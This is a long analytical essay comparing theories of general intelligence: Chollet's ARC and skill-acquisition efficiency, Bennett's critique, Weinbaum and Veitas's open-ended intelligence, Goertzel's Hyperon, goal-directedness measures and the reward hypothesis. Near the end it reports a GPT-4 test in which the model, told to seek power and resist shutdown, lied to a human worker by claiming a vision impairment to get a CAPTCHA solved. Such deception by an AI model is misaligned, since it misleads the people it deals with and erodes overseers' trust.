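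In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Gurevich (2024) likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but objects to the mathematics. The formulas use the lengths of the shortest programs, which depend on the programming language, and he shows that a ratio of these lengths can depend on it completely. If the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole takes 100, the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language that needs a million more bits for each, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1. Universal intelligence has a similar problem because it depends on the choice of reference machine. Gurevich grants that people could agree on a sensible language, but no program can estimate these lengths to within a fixed margin. He concludes that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the formulas.

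Gurevich also put Chollet's definition to the Turing Award winner Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Chollet had said that he was offering a useful target for research, not the one true definition. But a target is useful only if reaching it predicts something else that people care about.

### How ARC holds priors constant

Chollet admits that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He instead tried to design his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), so that everyone taking it could rely on the same priors. He took these from *Core Knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth or soon after. According to this theory, infants expect objects to hold together, to keep existing and to affect one another by contact. They expect some objects to be agents with goals. They also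 have a sense of small numbers and of basic geometry, such as distance and being inside something.

An ARC task shows about three examples, each a pair of coloured grids, and then a new input grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the matching output, with every cell correct, in at most three attempts. In one task, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often. Chollet left out words, arrows and pictures of familiar things, because people have to learn what those mean.

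He also controlled experience by allowing only a few examples per task and making most of the 1,000 tasks by hand, so developers couldn't generate unlimited practice material from a formula. He set aside 600 tasks for evaluation and kept 200 of those private.

All this makes the test fair only between test-takers that have those priors and little else. Chollet said that systems with more built-in knowledge should not take it, but a score does not show what knowledge a system started with. He also admitted that psychologists had not settled what infants know, that he had not measured the generalization difficulty of any task, and that nobody had shown whether ARC predicts performance on anything else. He suggested a better format, in which test-takers would ask for new examples until they could reliably solve the task and would be scored on how much feedback they had needed. That would measure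 learning more directly than counting right answers.

### Bennett: software apart from its body

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, criticises both Chollet's measure and universal intelligence for rating software alone. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether it succeeds also depends on its surroundings. Bennett writes *f*₁ for the program, *f*₂ for the hardware and *f*₃ for the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. Success depends on *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so nobody can work it out from *f*₁ alone. For example, if someone swaps the cables to a robot vacuum cleaner's left and right wheels, the same program that used to steer it around the furniture will make it hit the furniture.

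Bennett calls the idea of intelligence as a software mind *computational dualism*. Descartes thought the mind and body interact through the pineal gland, and Bennett thinks AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. He calls the resulting measures subjective because somebody has to choose the machine that interprets the software, and that choice can determine the score. Leike and Hutter's results on universal intelligence support this, as do Gurevich's extra million bits in Chollet's case. The objection applies less to ARC itself, where the tester measures how well a complete system, including its hardware, does on a fixed set of puzzles.

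Bennett's alternative treats body, environment and goals together as a *task*. If system A can complete every task that system B can, and more, then A is more adaptable and so more intelligent. Bennett intends this comparison to cover how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses, as well as what it can already do. Presumably, learning a game in 10 rounds is a different task from learning it in 10,000. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

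The comparison leaves many pairs unranked. A surgeon and a violin maker can each do things the other can't, so neither ranks as more adaptable. Counting tasks would produce a ranking, but someone would have to decide what counts as one task, and that choice looks about as subjective as choosing a Turing machine.

Bennett also argues that a learner should prefer the rule that constrains its behaviour least while still meeting the requirements, which may not be the simplest, or shortest, rule. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic this improved the rate of generalization by 110 to 500% over choosing the simplest rule. If the result holds more widely, it would help explain why some systems learn from fewer examples, but binary arithmetic is a narrow test.

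### A machine that knows nearly everything and learns slowly

Suppose a machine can answer any question today's experts can answer, but needs a million examples to learn a new card game. For Wang, it is intelligent only to the extent that it still adapts, and it would not be intelligent at all if it stopped learning. By Chollet's measure, it does badly on the subjects it already knows, because it has nothing left to generalize there, and badly on the card game, because it needs so much experience to learn it. On Bennett's account, neither the machine nor a person ranks above the other, because the machine can complete an enormous range of tasks but a person can complete some that it can't, such as learning the game in a few hours.

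Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, described the language models of the time as something like this machine. They wrote that a model got almost all of its knowledge from training and almost none from interaction. Voss's company was developing a rival approach. The description was too simple even then, because a language model can learn a new rule from the text it is given and use it until the conversation ends. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that definitions based on adaptation separate intelligence from stored competence, such as that of a calculator or a search engine, but those are easy cases because each does only one kind of thing.

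The machine that knows nearly everything is harder to dismiss. Psychologists distinguish *fluid* intelligence, roughly the ability to deal with new problems, from *crystallized* intelligence, or acquired knowledge and skill, and the everyday word covers both. Few would call an elderly professor unintelligent for being slow to learn a new language. Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion is only about acquiring skills efficiently, though he finds it hard to deny that doing so is one sign of intelligence. That seems about right. Wang and Chollet have identified a part of intelligence that tests of skill can miss, but they define intelligence as that part alone.

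Knowledge is also hard to separate from the ability to learn. Someone who knows fifty card games will usually learn another quickly, and Chollet concedes that the line between knowing things and knowing how to learn is partly subjective. A machine that knew nearly everything but still learned slowly would have to be unusually bad at using its knowledge.

### Measuring the experience of a model trained on the internet

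Applying Chollet's formula to a large language model requires knowing how much information each piece of training text could have provided about the task, which nobody can calculate. Developers can count the words, but the count is a poor measure of relevance. If the task is a card game, a single forum post explaining the winning strategy may provide nearly all the useful information, and a billion words about cookery almost none.

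The result also depends heavily on whether the training text counts as priors or as experience, because *P* can never exceed 1 and *E* has no upper limit. Suppose an engineer saves a copy of Slow after its 10,000 games and tests it as a new system on a related game. The copy already contains half of the solution, gets another tenth from a few rounds of play and has to work out the rest. Its result is 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.67. The 10,000 games added 400 to the bottom of the fraction when they counted as experience, but they add less than 0.5 now that they count as priors.

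A newly trained language model is in the same position as that copy. One could defend treating its training as priors by comparing it to evolution, which prepared human brains before birth, but Chollet gives a reason to doubt the comparison. Evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a long time and affect survival, so people can't be born knowing very much. A language model's training text, by contrast, may include last year's exam questions and answers.

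Testers can still measure something narrower by giving a model tasks written after its training ended and counting how many examples or attempts it needs. They can't be sure that the training text contained nothing similar, and Fletcher and Khan warn that strong benchmark results may partly reflect heavy optimization for familiar tasks. But such a test can compare how efficiently two trained models learn new tasks. It doesn't measure how efficiently either model learned from the internet during training, which was Joscha Bach's complaint.

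## Intelligence as self-organization

Wang, Chollet and Bennett disagree about how to judge a learner, but all three begin with a system that already exists and has tasks to do. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, wanted to know how such a system comes about. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) starts with people, whose general abilities come from a long process of development, and treats that development as the key to intelligence. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) extends the idea to systems of any kind. The paper uses *open-ended intelligence* to mean the process by which agents, their boundaries and their goals come into being.

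### What the goal-based definition takes as given

Their target is Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition. Weinbaum and Veitas think that anyone who uses it has already assumed four things.

The definition assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, which is easy to draw around a chess program but much harder to draw around an ant colony. It also assumes that the environment has its own rules before the agent arrives, and that the agent can discover and respond to these rules but can't change them. It assumes a goal, since without one no state of the world would be better than another. Finally, it assumes an agent that can already observe, remember and calculate, although real agents get these capacities through evolution and growth.

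Weinbaum and Veitas grant that all this is common sense, but they say Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out environments that contain other intelligent agents. That goes too far, because the environments in the definition can respond to everything the agent has done, so one could contain another program that learns. The definition does leave out agents that work out their goals by interacting with each other, because the environment supplies the rewards.

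Weinbaum and Veitas argue that an agent can't escape the limits of a particular goal by adopting a *universal goal* that covers all goals, much as AIXI's starting probabilities cover all computable environments. They call such a goal absurd because goals conflict. For example, heating a room to 25 degrees defeats the goal of having it at 15. An agent with every goal would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, so it needs some particular goal before it can act intelligently. This doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which never requires an agent to pursue every goal at once. But Legg and Hutter don't try to explain where an agent's goal comes from.

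Setting a goal already poses a problem, and Weinbaum and Veitas think general intelligence starts earlier, when the problem itself takes shape. Their main example is evolution, which they think deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does. Nobody set the ancestors of birds the problem of flying. An observer could describe wings as a solution to that problem only after wings existed.

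This leads to an old difficulty in philosophy. David Hume derived all knowledge from experience, but experience seems to need someone to have it. Immanuel Kant argued that a subject brings categories such as space and time to experience, but then the origin of the categories needs explaining. Weinbaum and Veitas follow the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who asked how subjects and objects could form together, without assuming either at the start.

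They call their account complementary to Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition because their account covers how agents with goals arise, while the definition covers how well those agents then achieve their goals.

### How an argument turns into a partnership

The mechanism comes from another French philosopher, Gilbert Simondon, who called it *individuation*, the process by which a distinct individual forms together with its surroundings. Simondon thought of any individual as a temporary stage in this process.

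Weinbaum and Veitas explain his terms with an example of two people arguing. To fill in the details, suppose Ines and Karl have inherited an orchard. Ines wants to sell it, Karl wants to keep it, and neither can do anything without the other's signature.

Their argument is *metastable*, meaning it is stable for now but could still change a lot. Ines may suddenly see Karl's point, or they may discover that they disagree more deeply than they thought.

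*Intensity*, here each person's desire to hold on to their view and win the other over, drives the change. It drops when they agree on something. If it gets too strong, they may stop arguing and start physically fighting.

Intensity comes from *incompatibility*. Ines and Karl are a problem for each other because they have to act jointly on one orchard. If each had inherited a separate orchard, they could have kept disagreeing without settling anything. *Disparity* is the extreme form of incompatibility, in which the two sides don't share the meaning of the signals they exchange. Karl says the orchard should "stay in the family" and means the deeds, while Ines thinks he means that the cousins should still come to the harvest. According to Weinbaum and Veitas, individuation always starts from disparity, so Ines and Karl have to develop a common language as well as reach an agreement.

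They do this by *transduction*, a chain in which structures (*S*) alternate with operations (*O*):

*S*₁ → *O*₁ → *S*₂ → *O*₂ → *S*₃ → …

Each structure limits which operations can come next, and each operation turns the current structure into one of a limited number of new ones. For Ines and Karl, the chain might go like this:

- ***S*₁:** The orchard has two owners who don't agree.
- ***O*₁:** Ines admits that she wants to sell because she has a debt to pay by spring.
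- ***S*₂:** They now agree that the orchard must bring in money by spring. They can no longer leave it as it is, but it makes sense to ask the neighbours for offers.
- ***O*₂:** Karl asks a neighbour whether she would rent it.
- ***S*₃:** The neighbour takes a five-year lease and pays the first year in advance.

Early in such a chain, almost anything can follow. Later, some structures and operations start to recur and stabilize each other, and an individual emerges. Here the individual is a partnership, with positions that belong to the pair and not just to Ines or Karl. They never settled who pays to replace the dying trees. Simondon called such leftover tensions *preindividual*, and they may later improve the partnership or break it up.

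Weinbaum and Veitas add that nobody can deduce the outcome from general principles or infer it from earlier cases, because each incompatibility is unique. That seems too strong, since a mediator who has watched a hundred families divide an inheritance can often guess how the next family will settle it.

### A landscape that changes

Ordinary self-organization also produces order out of tension without anyone imposing a plan. But the system usually settles into one of the stable states already available, as a ball comes to rest in a valley in a landscape. If Ines and Karl had only been haggling over a price, they would have moved up and down one scale until they stopped. In individuation, the landscape can change too, including the number of variables and how they are related. For example, the length of a lease wasn't a variable when Ines and Karl began arguing, but it became one later.

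A sceptic could reply that leases were possible all along, so a large enough landscape would have included them. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that nobody could draw that landscape beforehand, because what things can do together depends on relations they haven't yet formed. This is plausible for people but harder to apply to a computer, whose memory has a fixed number of possible states. A program on an isolated computer therefore stays within a space that an engineer could in principle have specified. Anything open-ended about the program must lie in the new descriptions people need to understand what it is doing.

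### Assemblages and sense-making

The partnership is an *assemblage*, Deleuze and Félix Guattari's term for a network of different parts, each of which is itself an assemblage. The parts work together but are independent enough to be replaced, as a hip or a heart valve can be. Weinbaum and Veitas distinguish a part's properties, which are more or less fixed, from its capacities, which depend on what the part interacts with. Ines's height is a property, while her ability to calm Karl down is a capacity that nobody could have discovered by examining her alone. Weinbaum and Veitas also treat general intelligence as a capacity, so they think no list of what it includes can be complete.

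An assemblage doesn't have to keep the same parts. Karl might hand his share to his daughter, who persuades Ines to make cider, and thirty years later the partnership might own no apple trees, even though most of it carried over at each step. Weinbaum and Veitas call this a *fluid identity* and think most individuals have one.

They connect this to cognition through *sense-making*, a term from the enactive theory of cognition, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind*. On that theory, a living thing acts to bring forth a world of things that matter to it, rather than passively receiving a ready-made one. Sugar matters to a bacterium, for example, because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo and other enactivists conclude that sense-making requires a system that already maintains itself, since otherwise nothing could be good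 or bad for it.

Weinbaum and Veitas reverse the order, so that sense-making comes first and produces the system for which things then make sense. At the start of Ines and Karl's argument there is no partnership, so nothing can be good or bad for it. By the time they talk about "a bad year for us", both the partnership and its bad years exist, and neither came first. Weinbaum and Veitas don't regard sense-making as a means of self-preservation, because it can also break up an identity.

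The example has a weakness, because Ines and Karl were already agents with goals before they started to argue. It shows how a pair acquires goals that its members didn't have, which is easier to explain than how agents arise at all. Weinbaum and Veitas would answer that Ines is herself an assemblage that formed in the same way from simpler parts. But they give no worked example in which agents emerge from parts that aren't already agents in some sense.

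### Coordination, scale and values

Later in the paper, Weinbaum and Veitas condense the theory into the principle that open-ended intelligence occurs when a population of different agents becomes increasingly coordinated. Agents can do this by changing whom they interact with. People in a multilingual crowd, for example, soon drift towards those they can understand, and connections in the brain grow stronger between neurons that fire together. Agents can also change how they behave, but this works only if they influence each other. If Ines changes Karl's behaviour but nothing he does ever affects her, no lasting pattern can form between them. Coordination also differs from sameness, since if two partners always did exactly the same thing, one of them would be redundant.

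The same process repeats at different scales. Individuals at one level combine to form those at the next, as cells form organisms and organisms form societies. Higher levels also affect lower ones, as when a stressful job affects someone's organs and eventually their cells. A new level can appear once there are enough individuals of a new kind and they differ enough from one another. Weinbaum and Veitas see no limit in principle to the number of levels, and therefore none to intelligence.

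Values also emerge from the process, whereas in reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward, and for enactivists the system's survival is valuable from the start. Weinbaum and Veitas compare values to prices in a market. Sellers in different corners start with different prices for the same goods, and the differences shrink as news spreads. Similarly, Karl may begin by thinking that a fair share depends on hours worked, and Ines that it depends on ownership. The theory calls these vague, conflicting starting points *proto-values*. If Karl and Ines settle on a rule and come to defend it, the rule becomes part of the partnership's identity.

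### Goertzel's attempts to build it

Weinbaum developed the theory further in his PhD thesis, *Open-Ended Intelligence*. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a software framework for AGI and reproduces a talk in which Ben Goertzel said that Weinbaum had made him reconsider his fixation on complex goals. Goertzel had also come to think that general intelligence might not need a crisp definition.

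In Goertzel's version, an intelligent system pursues both individuation, meaning its continued existence as an individual, and *self-transcendence*, meaning that it turns into something it couldn't previously have understood. It may pursue one goal for a while, then drop it and find another. Goertzel notes in *Open-Ended Motivations* that an observer can often identify the goal afterwards but generally can't predict the next one. He thinks his version is closest to Wang's definition, with fundamental transformation added. It differs from that of Weinbaum and Veitas, who deliberately didn't put survival before all other values.

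Hyperon stores its knowledge and its programs in one large network, so the programs can rewrite both the knowledge and themselves. Weinbaum and Veitas had used a self-rewriting program as an example of transduction, with the running code as the operation and the data as the structure. Goertzel and colleagues designed Hyperon so that developers could build systems with fixed top-level goals, self-organizing systems with no built-in goals, or anything in between.

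When Goertzel began programming, he found it "immensely challenging" to get self-organizing systems to achieve anything, and he understood why most of the field preferred hand-written rules. In the early 1990s he built systems meant to organize themselves by recognizing patterns, but they led to no practical applications. He couldn't tell whether they were too small or the whole approach was wrong. Later that decade his company Webmind tried to run large numbers of self-organizing agents over the internet, but the technology of the time wasn't good enough. He then moved to a more structured design, which ran more efficiently on ordinary computers. Goertzel got further when he imposed more of the order himself, though this doesn't show that self-organization can't produce general intelligence.

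Goertzel and colleagues wrote that Hyperon would succeed as an open-ended intelligence if it survived for a reasonable time and became a far broader kind of system than its makers could have imagined. It was far from this in 2023. They wrote that its early versions lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old, and that nobody understood well how the goals of a self-modifying system would evolve.

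Other engineers have made the idea more manageable by turning it back into goals. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes chat agents with two "overgoals". Individuation makes an agent more cautious and keeps its identity coherent, while transcendence makes it explore. A stability condition prevents small disturbances from growing into large changes of behaviour within a few cycles. The design is sensible, but the designers choose both overgoals in advance, which Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to avoid.

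### Rivers, galaxies and paperclips

The theory seems to apply to almost everything. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that galaxies, rivers, buildings and wars have some intelligence, because they all form through individuation. Wang's warning about overly broad definitions applies more strongly here than it did to ordinary software.

Their best reply is that this intelligence is mostly limited and already settled, whereas they are interested in systems that are still *becoming* intelligent, above all cognitive ones. They also refuse to draw a sharp line between cognitive systems and the rest, because they think the difference is one of degree. That isn't a problem in itself, since physicists can say that ice has a temperature without making "warm" meaningless. But physicists can measure temperature, so the reply is only as good as the available way of measuring how much more intelligent a child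 is than a river.

Goertzel's version is too narrow in another way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to cover the universe with paperclips. Goertzel argues that no open-ended intelligence would do this, because it would destroy itself in the process. He says such a machine might still be possible, but it would be more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence. Most people would find it odd to deny general intelligence to a machine that could outwit everyone on Earth, and calling it something else would not make it less dangerous.

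### The trouble with measuring it

Weinbaum and Veitas did sketch a measure. It uses *entropy*, *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit and two unrelated tosses have two. The first part of the measure, *integration*, is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group *P*:

*I*(*P*) = *H*(*p*₁) + *H*(*p*₂) + … − *H*(*P*).

It is zero if the agents ignore one another. The second part, *operational complexity*, is supposed to reflect how many different things the group can do. To calculate it, one divides the group in two in every possible way and works out how many bits each subgroup reveals about the other. One then averages the results for each size of the smaller subgroup and adds up the averages.

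Suppose four people vote on a long list of proposals, and each votes yes half the time.

| How they vote | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ignores the others | 0 | 0 |
| Two couples, each voting as one | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four vote alike | 3 | 2 |

The couples are less tightly bound than the unanimous group and score higher on complexity, as the theory requires. But Weinbaum and Veitas also write that unrelated agents have the highest operational complexity, even though under their own formula, such agents have a complexity of zero.

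They then define the group's intelligence as a function of the two numbers, but don't specify which function. If the numbers are simply added, the unanimous group scores higher than the couples, 5 to 4.33. If operational complexity counts five times as much, the couples score higher, 13.67 to 13. For a group of two, the numbers are always equal, so they can't show any balance between them. Ines and Karl would score one bit on each whether they always voted alike or always voted against each other.

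Weinbaum and Veitas concede much of this. They say that such numbers measure how strongly agents affect one another but not what the signals mean to them, and they doubt whether individuation can be quantified in general. Universal intelligence also leaves the choice of reference machine open, but Legg and Veness could pick a machine and test agents on it. Under Weinbaum and Veitas's account, nobody can calculate a score until someone picks a function.

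Goertzel proposes a different measure, though he thinks open-ended intelligence by its nature eludes formalization. An observer follows a chain of systems, each a continuation of the one before, and assesses how complex the environment it survives in is and how complex its interactions with that environment are. The result depends on the observer, who has to decide, for instance, whether the cider business is still the partnership that Ines and Karl began.

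In 2015, Weinbaum and Veitas still listed a working simulation among the challenges ahead. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), Veitas set out to design a computational model of individuation. The announcement of his thesis defence, *PhD defense Kabir Veitas "Synthetic Cognitive Development"*, describes a framework that combines independent programs exchanging messages with a method for moving through a network.

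Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses a machine learning definition of open-endedness, which requires a system to keep producing things that are new but still learnable. That is easier to test, but it covers what a system produces, not how the system came to exist. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) defines an open-ended intelligence as a self-organizing cognitive architecture that keeps transforming its own goals and its ways of representing the world. This is closer to Weinbaum and Veitas, but it starts with a cognitive architecture, whereas they wanted to explain how such architectures arise.

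### Whether anyone can state it clearly

Weinbaum and Veitas say their concept "can never be spoken of clearly". They defend it by pointing to babies, whose first speech is unclear and who would never learn to talk if they had to stay silent until they could speak clearly.

The comparison justifies a vague beginning, but it doesn't show that the concept must stay vague. Babies eventually speak clearly, and psychologists can describe babbling in plain terms while it is still going on. A confused, unpredictable process can still be described clearly. Much of the theory can be too, since the story of the orchard needs little of the theory's special vocabulary. The hardest part to state plainly is the claim that sense-making can happen before there is anyone for whom things make sense.

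## Goal achievement or self-organization: which models general intelligence better

Weinbaum and Veitas offered their theory as a complement to Legg and Hutter's, so in principle one can accept both. But they also thought that a definition based on goals misses the deeper part of intelligence. Whether they are right depends partly on how broadly "goal" is defined, because without some restriction the word covers everything.

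### Any behaviour maximizes something

Any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. Its behavior is optimal under a function that assigns 1 to exactly what it did and 0 to everything else it could have done. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that a machine can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but finds a closer connection between consistent preferences and goals than Shah does.

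So "this system achieves its goals" excludes nothing until someone says which goals are allowed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, equally often. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves one way or the other. It could have any of four fixed habits:

| The mouse always goes | Gets the cheese | Best at getting cheese? | Best at avoiding cheese? | Best at moving as it does? |
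|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards the cheese | always | yes | no | yes |
| away from the cheese | never | no | yes | yes |
| left | half the time | no | no | yes |
| right | half the time | no | no | yes |

All four of the mouse's habits are perfect if the utility can depend on the movements themselves. If it can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, always going left is best only for a mouse that doesn't care about cheese, and for that mouse every habit is equally good.

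MacDermott and colleagues turn this into a measure. They model a cheese-seeking mouse at each level of competence, keeping its behaviour otherwise as random as possible, and pick the model that best predicts the real mouse. The score is the average gain in the natural logarithm of the predicted probability, compared with predicting by coin toss. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes left scores 0. In a small simulation, they also made a target area larger and so easier to reach. This lowered the best strategy's score, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying to achieve it.

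Someone still has to choose which outcomes the utility can depend on. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals in a model's internal states. It suggests modelling it as emerging from the interaction of many agents, which is close to Weinbaum and Veitas's position. But researchers can state their choice of outcomes openly, and two who agree to ask about cheese and watch the same mouse will get the same score.

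Legg and Hutter avoid the problem because their environments supply the rewards, so an agent can fail. With suitable restrictions, the goal view also has consequences that aren't obvious. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can fully observe its environment and does nearly as well as possible on a varied enough set of simple goals, such as bringing the environment into a particular state, it must have learned an accurate model of how the environment behaves. The paper also gives methods for extracting that model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents don't perform equally well at everything, and so tests for an accurate model one part of the environment at a time.

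The self-organization view also covers too much, since rivers and galaxies form by individuation too, and it still lacks a usable measure. Its case would be much stronger if someone could measure individuation in many groups of programs and correctly predict from the results which groups would later master unfamiliar problems. The theory would then rule out some outcomes, and researchers could test it.

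### Whether a single number can express every goal

The goal view could also be too narrow. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that people can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if both this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition of intelligence are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

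*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) went further, proposing that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called this proposal so vague that it was almost meaningless, and said it relied on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. The complaint is fair if the reward can be anything, because every behaviour maximizes some reward. It is less fair to the bolder claim that one *simple* reward in a rich environment would produce many abilities, since researchers could try that and fail.

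Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow one rule that specifies an action for each situation. The designer can give a reward of +1 for the specified action and −1 for any other. But people often have goals that several behaviours would satisfy.

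Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some of these goals cannot be expressed by any *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step. Their simplest interesting case has two situations and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each situation.

To see why this is impossible, imagine a robot that goes back and forth between a north room and a south room. In each room it presses a red or a green button, and then it moves on whichever it pressed. It must use one colour in one room and the other colour in the other, but it doesn't matter which way round. The designer can choose four rewards:

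| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| North room | *a* | *b* |
| South room | *c* | *d* |

The two acceptable habits earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* per round trip, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable habits can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable habits optimal, the unacceptable ones are optimal too.

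The problem goes away if the robot remembers the last colour it pressed, because the designer can then give it one point whenever it presses a different colour. Legg and Hutter's environments can base a reward on everything that has happened so far, so Abel and colleagues' proof is no objection to universal intelligence. The proof matters more to engineers, who mostly use Markov rewards. Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks for small environments, 200 per setting, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable Markov reward.

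### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a goal has to be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if those preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. "I can't compare them" isn't allowed.
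- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: someone who ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third will find some gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as the banana.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

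The button task violates the last condition. Pressing green in the south room is the better choice after pressing red in the north room, but the worse choice after pressing green in the north room. The earlier step reverses the preference, and multiplying by a number from 0 to 1 can't do that.

Memory doesn't help with every failure. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants its trips to be as fast as possible but to use no more than 10 units of energy on average. Route A takes 30 minutes and 8 units, and route B takes 20 minutes and 12 units. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss sends half the taxis along route C, which takes 40 minutes and 4 units. If the others take A, the averages are 35 minutes and 6 units. If they take B, the averages are 30 minutes and 8 units. Both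 plans are within the limit, so the company prefers B, which is faster. Giving each route a fixed score and comparing the average scores can't produce both preferences.

Completeness is also doubtful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can only express goals whose values are all comparable, and philosophers have questioned whether people can always compare values such as justice and mercy. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reply to Silver and colleagues that a reward expressed as a single number is not enough.

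These results count against treating every goal as a single number, but they give little support to self-organization. The taxi company's goal is clear even though no reward expresses it, and a supporter of the goal view could use several scores or a set of logical rules instead. Stronger evidence for self-organization would be a purpose that nobody could state in advance in any language, because it takes shape only as people pursue it.

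### Where goals come from

The best reason to take the self-organization view seriously is that a theory that starts with an agent and its reward doesn't explain how goals first arose. The earliest living things presumably wanted nothing, and some animals now want food, sleep and company, so goals must have appeared somewhere in between.

Supporters of the goal view can reply that natural selection works like a fixed objective of leaving more descendants, and that creatures with goals of their own did well at it. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) similarly argues that if people learn by maximizing reward, then evolution shaped their bodies' reward signals over millions of years so that they would pursue more specific goals, such as getting to the refrigerator.

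An outer objective can produce inner goals that differ from it. If a mouse is trained with cheese that is always on the left, it may learn to seek cheese, or it may just learn to go left. The trainer won't find out which until the cheese is on the right. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people may decide to have no children and pursue other goals, such as composing music.

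But "leave more descendants" is a fixed objective only in a weak sense, because the traits it favours keep changing. A tall tree gets more light than its neighbours only until they grow too. Someone could define the objective broadly enough to cover whatever turns out to work, but that comes close to assigning a score of 1 to the history that actually happened. The reply is much stronger in a laboratory, where a programmer can write down the scoring rule before training starts.

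Child development is hard to use as evidence for either view because both can explain the same behavior. A toddler may stack blocks to reach a biscuit and, a week later, stack them for fun. On the goal-achievement view, curiosity and her parents' approval may have been rewards all along. On the self-organization view, she and her parents, who have now bought her more blocks, may be changing each other's aims. To decide between the two, someone would have to test whether a fixed list of inborn rewards predicts what she takes up next better than the history of how she and her parents have influenced each other.

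Adults' changing goals raise the same difficulty. In the 2023 talk that Goertzel and colleagues reproduce, Goertzel said Weinbaum's theory rang true to him because he often sets goals and then redefines or abandons them. Many people would describe themselves the same way. But a person's goals may change while a deeper goal stays the same, as when someone who gives up the violin for politics wanted to be admired all along.

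Roli and colleagues, quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), think a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its own goals without human intervention. Calderonio doubts that what machines do counts as action. He imagines an automated car factory that runs out of a part, changes the design and makes a substitute from other parts. He denies that the robots decided to do this, because a person pressed the start button and the robots' program already gave them the ability to adapt. This argument seems to rule out human decisions too, since people didn't choose their own ability to adapt either.

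Machines already form subordinate goals that nobody gave them. Calderonio describes a test of GPT-4 in which testers told it to gain power and become hard to shut down. GPT-4 asked a worker on an online platform to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted GPT-4 to reason about its reply. It concluded that it should hide that it was a robot and claimed to have a vision impairment, though nobody had told it to pretend to be a person. The testers had still set the main goal and given it hints, so this wasn't the independence that Roli and colleagues mean.

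### Whether goals and intelligence can be separated

If a system can acquire almost any goal, perhaps any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. For example, if a programmer reverses the scores a chess program gives to positions, its search will look for ways to lose as thoroughly as it used to look for ways to win. MacDermott and colleagues' measure likewise gives the same score, 0.69, to a mouse that always avoids the cheese and one that always gets it.

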